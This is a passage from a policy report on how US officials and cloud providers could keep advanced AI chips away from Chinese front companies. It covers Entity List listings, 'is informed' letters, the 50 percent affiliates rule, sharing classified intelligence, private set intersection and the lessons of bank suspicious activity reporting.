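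The Entity List has more force against companies that buy chips to rent them out, as Megaspeed did, but here too experts disagree about its reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the Megaspeed listing would do almost nothing to stop it from buying Nvidia chips, because Commerce had left out a designation called Footnote 4. That designation extends a listing to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That reading seems the better one, and it means the omission matters mainly for weaker chips. Still, companies on the same list can face different restrictions. According to McGuire, Commerce had given Footnote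 4 to Chinese companies it listed over similar concerns.

### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS sends these letters under clauses in the export regulations that cover dangerous uses, such as military use, supercomputing and advanced chipmaking. The clauses let BIS tell a company that a specified transaction needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will be put to such a use.

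Officials identify a buyer, product or factory that worries them, then choose which sellers to notify. They can notify a seller by telephone if they send a signed letter within two working days. From then on the seller needs a license for the transactions described, although BIS sometimes allows time to complete existing orders. The End-User Review Committee does not have to vote, and the public has no chance to comment. BIS does not publish the letters, so outsiders mostly learn of them from leaks or companies that have to warn their shareholders about lost sales.

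Nvidia gave such a warning in August 2022, telling investors that the government had required a license, effective immediately, for exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia because of the risk of military use. The requirement put about $400 million of expected sales that quarter in doubt. AMD reported a similar restriction on one of its chips but expected little effect on its revenue. Six weeks later, in October 2022, a public BIS rule applied limits on advanced chips to all sellers.

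In November 2024 Reuters reported that Commerce had sent a letter ordering TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips. A few weeks earlier, TSMC had told Commerce that one of its chips had turned up in a Huawei product. BIS also followed this letter with a general rule, issued in January 2025 for chip foundries.

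Other letters never led to a general rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and reported in July that officials had assured it they would grant licenses. In May 2025 BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence. Synopsys stopped selling in China and withdrew its financial forecast. BIS withdrew the letters in early July, after the United States and China reached a trade deal. The software was still just as useful for designing chips, so a recipient could not have predicted the withdrawal by studying its customers.

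A case from April 2026 shows what officials can contribute. According to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, Commerce ordered several makers of chip equipment to stop sending certain tools to two factories linked to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients of the order. The website of Hua Hong's manufacturing business describes one of the factories as making 28- and 22-nanometer chips, an older technology, but Reuters had reported that engineers were developing far more advanced 7-nanometer chips there. The website does not mention the other factory. A toolmaker that relied on the customer's own description would have had little reason to stop, though by March 2026 it could have read about the first factory in the press.

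A letter binds only its recipient, so competitors can keep selling to the same customer unless a general rule forbids it or they themselves know something that makes the sale illegal. Hua Hong may be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones, and McGuire warned that the order would have no effect unless it also covered the toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries.

A similar gap may have opened in the chip trade. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, McGuire and others thought foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy the best chips without a license. According to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), Nvidia said it still could not ship them because a letter from Commerce clearly required a license. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported over the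 year. If Nvidia's account is accurate, sellers without a letter, such as server makers, may have shipped many of them. BIS maintains that the license requirement had applied since 2023, but a company with a letter had much less room for doubt than one that had to interpret the rules itself.

Because these letters apply to exports, they would probably be of little use against an American provider renting out servers in the United States. BIS could more easily notify a company that sells chips to a particular foreign data center, or the data center itself if it plans to use its chips for a new customer.

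### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, which name matching will miss. The United States listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. In the meantime, Inspur used some of them to get around the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

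In September 2025 BIS tried to solve this with a general rule, the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so one with 30 percent and another with 20 percent are enough, as The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a Singapore data center, the rule covers the data center, although the listed company's indirect share is only 25 percent. If the listed company owned 49 percent of the holding company and had no listed co-owners, the rule would not cover the data center even if the holding company owned all of it. Control through board seats does not trigger the rule, though it may call for further inquiry.

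Under this rule the government still judges the risk, having already decided that the parent is dangerous, but the seller has to find the subsidiaries. The official list would no longer be complete, so a search that found nothing would no longer show that a customer is not covered. A seller that knows a listed company owns part of its customer, but not how much, has to find out the share or apply for a license, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) adds that the rule imposes strict liability, so a seller that missed the connection can ask for a smaller penalty but cannot use its ignorance as a complete defense.

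Tracing ownership is easier than judging a customer's intentions, but every seller has to search foreign company registers separately when BIS could publish the subsidiary's name. BIS's estimate of the burden omits most of this work. In its Federal Register notice suspending the rule (2025), BIS calculated that a year's suspension would mean 245 fewer license applications. At BIS's figure of about 30 minutes each, that is roughly 120 hours of work a year for all exporters combined. Exporters would spend much more time investigating customers who turn out not to need a license.

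The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, under a truce in which China suspended its limits on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, in line with an extension of the truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will then return automatically unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring advises that sellers must investigate unclear ownership shares even during the suspension, which seems to conflict with BIS's 2025 statement that it was suspending all the changes the rule had made.

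In the meantime BIS has to name subsidiaries one at a time. *USA setzen Firma Megaspeed in Nvidia-Kontroverse auf schwarze Liste* (finanzen.at, 2026) reported that in November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. A subsidiary that Megaspeed registered in December would not be on the list. The new rules for Malaysia and Singapore would still require it to get a license for advanced chips in those countries, even if no one had connected it with Megaspeed.

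### Lists of approved companies

Officials can also list the companies they trust and require a license for everyone else. That requirement covers new shell companies, which a blacklist misses because nobody has heard of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose this method for chip foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. It explained in January 2025 that Chinese buyers persistently used shell companies and intermediaries, and that a designer could lie about how powerful its chip would be. A foundry may be unable to check, because its contract can forbid it to analyze the design and the design file may not reveal the finished chip's performance. Advanced chips are presumed to need a license. A foundry can overcome that presumption by relying on an approved packaging company, or if the designer is on BIS's approved list or meets published criteria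 that make it "authorized". Companies apply for the approved lists, and the End-User Review Committee decides.

McGuire said that foundries stopped having to make these extra checks when BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule again imposes a worldwide license requirement on foundries, with exceptions for approved and authorized designers. According to Holland & Knight, designers can be authorized only if they have headquarters in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries friendly to the United States, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. An Israeli company with a clean record is therefore treated much like an unknown company.

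The voting rules also make approval hard to get. Under a separate program, BIS lets "validated end-users" receive specified goods without applying for a license each time. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee to approve such a company but only a majority to remove it. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority, and removing it takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore block a company's approval as a validated end-user or its removal from the Entity List.

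The January 2025 system included a validated end-user program for foreign data centers, which the November 2026 rule abolished. Holland & Knight reports that BIS kept a form of advance approval for the United Arab Emirates, where advanced chips need a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies. Officials can manage advance approval for a limited number of chip designers or data center operators. A large cloud provider opens far too many accounts for them to approve each customer, so they would have to limit approval to customers who rent hundreds of chips. A four-month-old Malaysian company with genuine papers and unexplained money would then need the agreement of every department on the committee before it could rent that many.

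## Giving providers classified threat intelligence

Officials sometimes know that a company is a front even when nothing in its paperwork shows it. For example, an American agency might intercept a message in which a Chinese military institute tells the director of a Malaysian company which chips to rent, or an informant at the institute might name the company. A provider could investigate the company for a month and find nothing, because it has no access to the intercepted message or the informant.

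A provider that judges its own customers will accept some that the government already knows to be dangerous. To prevent this, the provider could send its data to the agency, or the agency could share its intelligence with the provider. The second option leaves most customers' records with the provider. It helps only with front companies that intelligence agencies have noticed, and outsiders cannot know how many they miss. American agencies have shared intelligence this way for years to counter hackers, so most of the evidence comes from that work.

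### Clearances for staff and premises

The most direct method is a security clearance, which lets an individual see classified information after a background investigation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, including 396 granted that year, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Officials told the inspectors that this was enough. The total covers all the department's information-sharing programs, so probably only a small share of the clearances belong to people who decide which cloud customers to accept.

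A cleared employee can go to a government office and hear that a customer is a front company. To store classified documents or receive classified messages at work, the provider also needs approved premises. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the provider's application, and officials examine whether foreigners own or control the provider. The process often takes months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have cleared staff and secure rooms because they do classified work for the government, but neoclouds usually don't.

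Providers can receive classified intelligence more easily than they can use it. If the link between the Malaysian company and the institute is secret, the employee cannot record it in the customer's file or explain it to the sales team. If the Malaysian company's name is secret, she cannot type it into the provider's ordinary screening software. She can refuse the customer, but a manager without a clearance cannot check whether she was right.

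### Unclassified summaries

Agencies can also remove the classified details from a report and share the rest. One Treasury office does this for banks. It rewrites cyber threat reports, mostly from the department's own intelligence staff, at an unclassified level after those staff have verified them, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). An agency could summarize its intelligence on a front company in one sentence, stating that the company buys for a military institute, without mentioning the intercept or the informant.

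Anyone at the provider could read such a sentence, but they could not judge how reliable it was, because they would not know whether it rested on ten intercepted messages or on one informant with a grudge. In practice, the agency would make the risk judgment and the provider would carry it out under its own name.

Summaries also take time, because the agency that collected the intelligence has to agree that nothing in the text exposes its source. The delay matters less for front companies than for hackers, because a front that has signed a one-year contract for 2,000 chips will still be renting them after a month's review.

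Commerce shared no cyber threat indicators with companies in 2023 or 2024, according to the joint report, and Defense and Treasury shared no classified ones. These findings concern hacking, and BIS can warn companies separately through "is informed" letters. Still, the findings suggest that Commerce, the department most interested in front companies, has little practice sharing threat intelligence with companies.

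### Machine-readable indicators

Cyber threat indicators are technical details, such as an internet address that attackers use or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Computers can act on them without anyone reading a report. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, has run separate systems for classified and unclassified indicators.

Through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the government gave classified threat indicators to approved security companies, which used them to filter their customers' internet traffic. The customers did not see the indicators. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of companies that run critical infrastructure, and it closed the service that December. It told the inspectors that classified indicators had required more technology and manpower "than any assumed successes warranted."

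This is the most discouraging evidence about sharing secrets with providers, though it comes from a somewhat different task. Filtering traffic requires special equipment that runs all the time, whereas a list of 200 front companies would fit on a few sheets of paper. A provider would still need cleared staff and secure premises to use the list.

The unclassified system, Automated Indicator Sharing, is free and voluntary and sends indicators from machine to machine in real time. Participation fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The number of indicators fell from about 12 million in 2020 to 0.8 million in 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, according to The Washington Times (2024). The number recovered to about 10 million in 2024, but one private contributor supplied 83 percent of the indicators in the collection for federal agencies and 89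 percent of those in the public collection. The system costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $9,500 per remaining participant.

Audits of the information-sharing system's usefulness are mixed. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported that the information shared in 2019 and 2020 was not always good enough to identify and stop threats. Private participants interviewed for the 2025 audit found the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached gave feedback. Recipients told CISA that sorting the indicators was a bigger problem than their number. A bank, for example, has little use for warnings about water pumps. The inspectors also judged sharing timely after examining 34 of some 11 million indicators, but did not say how long it took.

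The same technology could carry a list of front companies with their names, registration numbers and owners. The list would have hundreds or thousands of entries and need much less sorting. The agencies would still have to be willing to release it.

### The NSA and the FBI

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, focuses its work with companies on defense contractors. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, exchanges information with companies through a program called Under Advisement. The FBI sends industry alerts, briefs company employees who hold security clearances, and shares threat indicators from its investigations.

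The FBI's casework seems best suited to front companies. An agent investigating one may know which provider it uses and can tell that provider alone. This reveals the company's name to the provider, as a lookup request does, but not to the provider's competitors. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits cooperation between the FBI and companies with containing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American telephone networks. The law firm relies partly on the FBI's praise for an operation the FBI took part in, so this is not strong evidence of how well the cooperation worked.

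### The 2015 sharing act in December 2026

The legal basis for much of this exchange is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires agencies to have procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with people at companies who have security clearances, and declassified ones more widely. Companies may exchange indicators with the government and each other after removing personal details they know are unrelated to the threat.

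The act expired after 30 September 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February. That extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry date. A stopgap funding law then extended the act to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

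In early December 2026 the act was therefore in force but due to expire within days. The House had passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035. Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, had blocked any long renewal unless it also barred officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first step toward a vote on a combined bill for government funding and possibly defense, but negotiators had not released its text.

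The lapses may have done less damage than industry groups feared. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

While the act is in force, it protects a company from lawsuits over what it shares. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must dismiss any suit against a private company for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving indicators, if the company followed the act's rules. The act also exempts such sharing from antitrust law, so competing providers can warn each other about a hacker.

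The protection probably does not extend to warnings about front companies. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) ties an indicator to a cybersecurity threat, which must involve a possible unauthorized effort to harm an information system or the data on it. A front company that only rents chips makes no such effort, so a provider that told another the company worked for a military institute could not count on the act if the company sued. The liability section also does not mention refusing customers. A hacker whom a provider cut off after a warning could still sue for breach of contract, though most providers' terms of service would give him a weak case.

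Officials can tell a provider about a front company without relying on the act, but doing so changes the provider's legal position. The act doesn't require a company that receives a cyber threat indicator to respond to it. Under export law, however, a data center operator has knowledge once an official tells it that a customer is a front for a Chinese company, and it may break the law if it then lets that customer have more chips. An operator that cares mainly about revenue may therefore prefer not to be told.

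### Comparing lists without showing them

An agency may be unwilling to share its list of suspected fronts with a provider, and the provider may be unwilling to share its customer list. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets them find the names on both lists without revealing the other names.

Suppose a provider has three customers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and an agency suspects two companies, Cedar and Dogwood.

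1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each name into a number. Here Alder becomes 5, Birch 12, Cedar 20 and Dogwood 40.
2. Each side picks a secret number. The provider picks 3 and the agency picks 7.
3. The provider raises its customers' numbers to the power of 3, divides each result by 101 and keeps only the remainder. It sends these remainders to the agency.
4. The agency raises what it received to the power of 7, again keeps the remainders, and returns them in the same order.
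5. The agency does the same with its own two names, using its secret 7, and sends the results to the provider, which applies its secret 3.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public number | 5 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Provider's list after the provider's secret | 24 | 11 | 21 | |
| Provider's list after both secrets | 16 | 29 | 82 | |
| Agency's list after the agency's secret | | | 33 | 83 |
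| Agency's list after both secrets | | | 82 | 26 |

The order of the two secrets doesn't matter, because cubing a number and then raising it to the seventh power gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. Cedar therefore comes out as 82 on both lists. The provider sees the match and knows that 82 belongs to its third customer. It also sees 26, but cannot tell that this stands for Dogwood. The agency learns only that the provider has three customers, unless the provider sends the last row back.

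With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that no computer could do this. The secrets are necessary because company registers are public. If the two sides exchanged the public numbers, the agency could run every registered company through the formula and see which were customers.

The comparison takes little computing. With a million customers and 10,000 suspects, each side performs about a million operations. One processor core can do at least 10,000 a second, so each side's work takes under two minutes, and the two sides exchange about 64 megabytes. The harder part is probably administrative, since officials would have to let a disguised version of a secret list leave a classified network, and both sides would have to agree on how to write names.

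That agreement matters because the method finds only exact matches, and "Cedar Labs" and "Cedar Labs Ltd" produce unrelated numbers. The two sides can remove endings such as "Ltd", enter several spellings of each name, or compare registration numbers instead. These steps won't find a company that registered last week under a name the agency doesn't know, but comparing owners, telephone numbers or bank accounts might.

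Private set intersection also does not check that either party's list is genuine. A provider could enter every company in Singapore's register and learn which of them the agency suspects. The agency could enter the same register and learn which companies are the provider's customers. Limits on the length of each list would help, as would an auditor who checked that the provider's entries were real customers. Even when both parties are honest, the provider learns a secret name from a match but not why the agency suspects that customer.

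### Objections and replies

Sharing a secret with more people makes a leak more likely, but the number of new recipients need not be large. Five employees at each of 20 providers would be 100 people, about a twentieth of the number of private-sector clearances that DHS already maintains. A refusal can also reveal a source. If only three people knew who owned the Malaysian company, its owners will wonder which of them talked. Withholding the reasons from the provider protects the source better than choosing the recipients carefully, but it leaves the provider unable to judge the evidence.

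A front company that is refused service may also realize that somebody is watching it, and rent chips elsewhere under another name. Investigators might prefer that the provider keep serving the company and watch what it does. American police sometimes ask banks to keep a suspicious account open for the same reason. A data center covered by BIS's remote-access rule would need written assurance that BIS would not punish it for continuing to serve the company.

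Foreign staff are a more serious difficulty, because with few exceptions only American citizens can get an American clearance, and large providers employ compliance staff in many countries. Many of the companies that most need the information are foreign data centers, which cannot receive it in classified form. Unclassified channels can reach them, and Automated Indicator Sharing already includes some foreign companies and governments. An agency could also warn the American chip seller instead of the data center, or ask an allied government to pass on the warning, though a government such as Malaysia's might not want to act on an American accusation it could not examine.

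Sharing classified intelligence also favors companies that already have clearances. A front company that Microsoft turns away can go to a neocloud that has not received the intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* gives the neocloud no right to information just because similar information was shared with another company. A cleared intermediary could check customers' names for many small providers and answer only yes or no, much as the security companies in Enhanced Cybersecurity Services filtered traffic for their customers. Each secure room would serve more companies, which might avoid some of the costs that led CISA to close that service.

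The hardest objection to answer is that nobody at the provider can explain some refusals. If an innocent company has the same name as a front company, the employee who refuses it cannot ask the question that would clear up the mistake. Courts can handle secret evidence, but a customer who is told only that no chips are available has no reason to go to court. The 2015 act requires agencies to have procedures for telling recipients when an indicator turns out to be wrong, and a similar requirement for information about front companies would correct the errors that officials discover. Officials would discover more errors if providers reported every refusal to the agency, with the registration number and owners of the company they turned away.

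## Suspicious activity reports and the problem of too many of them

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) send information from companies to officials, the opposite direction from intelligence sharing. American banks have filed them since 1996. Cloud providers could file similar reports, so it matters how well the system works for banks and what has happened as it has grown.

### How a bank produces a report

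Most reports begin with software that monitors payments and raises an alert when one matches a rule or departs from the customer's habits. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. If a restaurant deposits $9,000 in cash on a Monday, for example, the analyst may conclude that it had a good weekend and close the alert. If the analyst cannot explain the payment, the case goes to a compliance officer, who decides whether to file a report. According to the GAO, banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. The report lists the people and accounts involved and describes what looked wrong.

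The bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Employees may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank if the customer finds out and sues.

A bank that fails to report suspicious activity can face large penalties. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties, nearly all of it against TD Bank, which had not monitored most of its transactions. No comparable penalty exists for reporting an innocent customer, who normally never learns of the report and so cannot complain. Banks once reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, for suspected money laundering.

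A bank's main cost in filing a report is staff time, and estimates of that time differ widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares FinCEN's figure of 1.98 hours per report with an average of 21.41 hours in a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. The institute has a reason to prefer a high number, but two hours seems short for a report that includes any real investigation.

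SAR filings have risen every year recently. FinCEN received 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (Forvis Mazars, 2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The fiscal year ends three months earlier, but that does not explain a gap of 700,000. Both counts are growing, although some of the growth may reflect more fraud rather than more cautious banks.

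### Why higher fines can leave the agency knowing less

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models defensive overfiling, in which a bank reports weak suspicions to avoid a penalty. The model covers a single transfer that may or may not be money laundering.

1. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it sees either a warning sign or no warning sign, and both can mislead.
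2. The bank chooses whether to file a report, which also costs something. It cannot convey how strong its suspicion is, so the agency sees only whether a report exists.
3. The agency decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the agency uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for having reported a legal transfer.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and a warning sign appears on 90 percent of the laundering transfers and 10 percent of the legal ones. A bank that monitors all 1,000 sees the sign on 180 transfers, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are legal. Of the 820 transfers without the sign, 10 are laundering, or 1.2 percent.

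Suppose the agency's best policy is to investigate each transfer hard enough that its chance of finding out whether the transfer is laundering matches the probability of laundering. A transfer that is 50 percent likely to be laundering would get an investigation with a 50 percent chance of finding out. If the bank reports only the 180 transfers with a warning sign, 90 of them are laundering, and the agency uncovers 45 of the 100 cases on average.

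The bank, however, also worries about the 820. It will report a transfer even without a warning sign when

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

If a report costs $500, and the chances of laundering and of discovery are both 1.2 percent, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $3.4 million. The agency then receives 1,000 reports. Every transfer now looks equally likely to be laundering, at 10 percent, so the agency investigates each one lightly and uncovers 10 cases instead of 45. It would also uncover 10 if the bank reported nothing.

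Fines can also be too low, because a bank that expects to pay little will not monitor at all. In this example, if monitoring costs $50 a transfer, the fine has to be at least about $130,000. Takáts therefore recommends fines high enough that banks monitor transfers but low enough that they don't report everything.

In Takáts's model, charging banks a fee for each report also helps, because it discourages them from reporting weak suspicions. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole so that banks did not lose by it on average. He also suggests a safe harbor, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. His oddest result is that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the agency will investigate more and a bank that misses something is already more likely to be caught. Commerce officials who want higher penalties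 for export violations because advanced chips are so important would be doing the opposite.

The evidence that American banks have passed the ceiling is suggestive at best. Takáts shows that fines and reports rose steeply after the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the decline has many possible causes, including prosecutors' other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. In Takáts's model, more pressure has that effect only if fines start out below the floor.

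The model's weakest assumption is that the agency sees only whether a report exists. Real reports contain names and a narrative, and investigators mostly find them by searching. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of the database of SARs and other bank reports in fiscal year 2025. A weak report on somebody nobody searches for takes up no investigator's time. Overfiling therefore harms SARs more as alarms than as records, though it also leaves the government with a large file on people who did nothing wrong.

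### What investigators do with the reports

FinCEN's figures suggest that American investigators use the reports mainly as records to consult rather than as leads. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent of cases opened by IRS criminal investigators had at least one bank report on the main subject, but only 11.7 percent of investigations began with one. The FBI linked such reports to 38.8 percent of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of its active investigations into international terrorism.

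People under investigation in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 SARs that year, or 0.4 percent of all those filed. The share of useful reports must be higher, because many other agencies use the database and a report can become useful years later, but nobody has a good estimate.

The banks' own survey found a similar pattern. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 large banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of SARs that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement was 4 percent. An investigator can read a SAR without contacting the bank, so this figure does not prove waste, though banks often quote it as proof. It also leaves out the banks that don't keep track.

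FinCEN also has a survey, in which 91 percent of respondents called the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. The roughly 1,400 respondents all already searched the database, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly found that the government doesn't know enough to settle the question. In 2019 it reported that banks did not consistently receive the existing measures of the reports' usefulness, according to regreport.info's *GAO lists 4 recommendations for improving communications about BSA/AML reporting* (2019). In 2022 it found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). In 2024 the GAO still wanted a consistent method of tracking the outcomes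 of illicit-finance cases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by not publishing all the data needed to judge the system.

Officials have begun to say openly that they get too many low-value reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance telling banks that they need not file a SAR merely because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, and need not write down their reasons for not filing. The law had required neither, but banks did both because examiners might ask, which is the kind of caution Takáts's model predicts. The guidance came after the end of fiscal year 2025, so that year's count does not reflect any effect it had.

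In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk areas, and it took comments until June. Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measured success by the volume of policies and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. But the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal would not change the SAR requirements. Raising the dollar threshold would reduce the number of reports more directly. The GAO reported in 2020 that doubling it would have cut the number of SARs filed in 2018 by 21 percent, but law enforcement agencies worried about losing information.

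### False alarms without any fear of fines

An agency can receive far too many reports even if no provider files defensively. Suppose 100 of a cloud provider's million accounts belong to malicious customers. The provider's software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the harmless accounts, which would be a good result.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
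| Malicious | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

If the provider reports every flag, the agency receives about 10,000 reports, of which 90, or one in 112, concern a malicious customer. Malicious customers are so rare that even software with a small error rate flags far more legitimate customers than malicious ones. This is known as the base-rate problem.

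Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more malicious accounts, since even perfect detection would add only 10 true reports. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the agency would receive about 1,000 false reports, and one report in 12 would be true. For half the reports to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall below one in 10,000.

Banks get closer to this by having people review the software's flags before filing reports. If an analyst dismissed 90 percent of the false flags in the example and wrongly dismissed 10 percent of the true ones, 81 true reports and about 1,000 false ones would remain. The provider would have to review 10,000 accounts, and the larger providers, which have many more than a million accounts, would have to review more.

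### Reports of child abuse material

Online companies, including cloud providers, already report child sexual abuse material to a central body. Federal law requires American companies to report any such material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC tries to locate the people involved and passes the report to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total.

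Reports have grown less dramatically than the total suggests. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an audit of the published figures, found that reports grew linearly over a decade, largely because social media companies gained users. Even so, NCMEC and the police have a very heavy workload.

The quality of reports varies a great deal. NCMEC separates referrals, which usually give details of the user and a possible location, from "informational" reports, which contain too little to act on or concern images it has already received many times. According to *Briefly*, a policy summary on reporting by online platforms, informational reports fell from about half of the total in 2023 to 22 percent in 2024. Better reporting accounts for only part of that fall, because NCMEC also began letting companies bundle duplicate reports of the same viral image into one.

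The most relevant example for cloud computing is Amazon, whose AI services submitted more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data in 2025, about 5 percent of all reports the CyberTipline received. None contained information about an offender or victim that anyone could act on. Nothing suggests that Amazon meant to overwhelm the police. The law required it to report what it found but left the contents of a report largely to its discretion.

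Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes how investigators cope, drawing on interviews with 66 people at companies, police forces, NCMEC and other organizations. Officers felt overwhelmed by the volume of reports, but they had more trouble deciding which one to open first. Two reports might each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image, with nothing to show that one would lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader was abusing. Interviewees still considered the system enormously valuable because it leads to rescues and arrests.

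Many reports were poor because companies would not assign engineers to fill in the reporting form's fields automatically, and because experienced staff left without writing down what they knew. NCMEC could not simply tell companies what to send, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it acts as part of the government, and a company that searched its users' files on government instructions might need a warrant. Companies had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time an officer asked for it. Congress extended the period to a year in 2024.

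### Designing a report for cloud providers

Providers could avoid some excess reports by reporting facts rather than suspicions. Banks already do this for cash, reporting every transaction above $10,000 whether or not it looks odd. A cloud version might require a report on any customer that rents more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips at once. The provider could read the number from its billing system and would have no reason to file defensively, because the rule would not require it to judge whether the customer was suspicious.

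Objective triggers can also produce useless reports if the threshold is too low. Financial institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2025, more than four times the number of SARs, and the GAO recommended reducing the number of reports that investigators never use. Some agencies told the GAO that large reports combining unrelated people were not useful. A cloud provider would create the same problem if it reported a reseller's 5,000 chips as belonging to a single customer.

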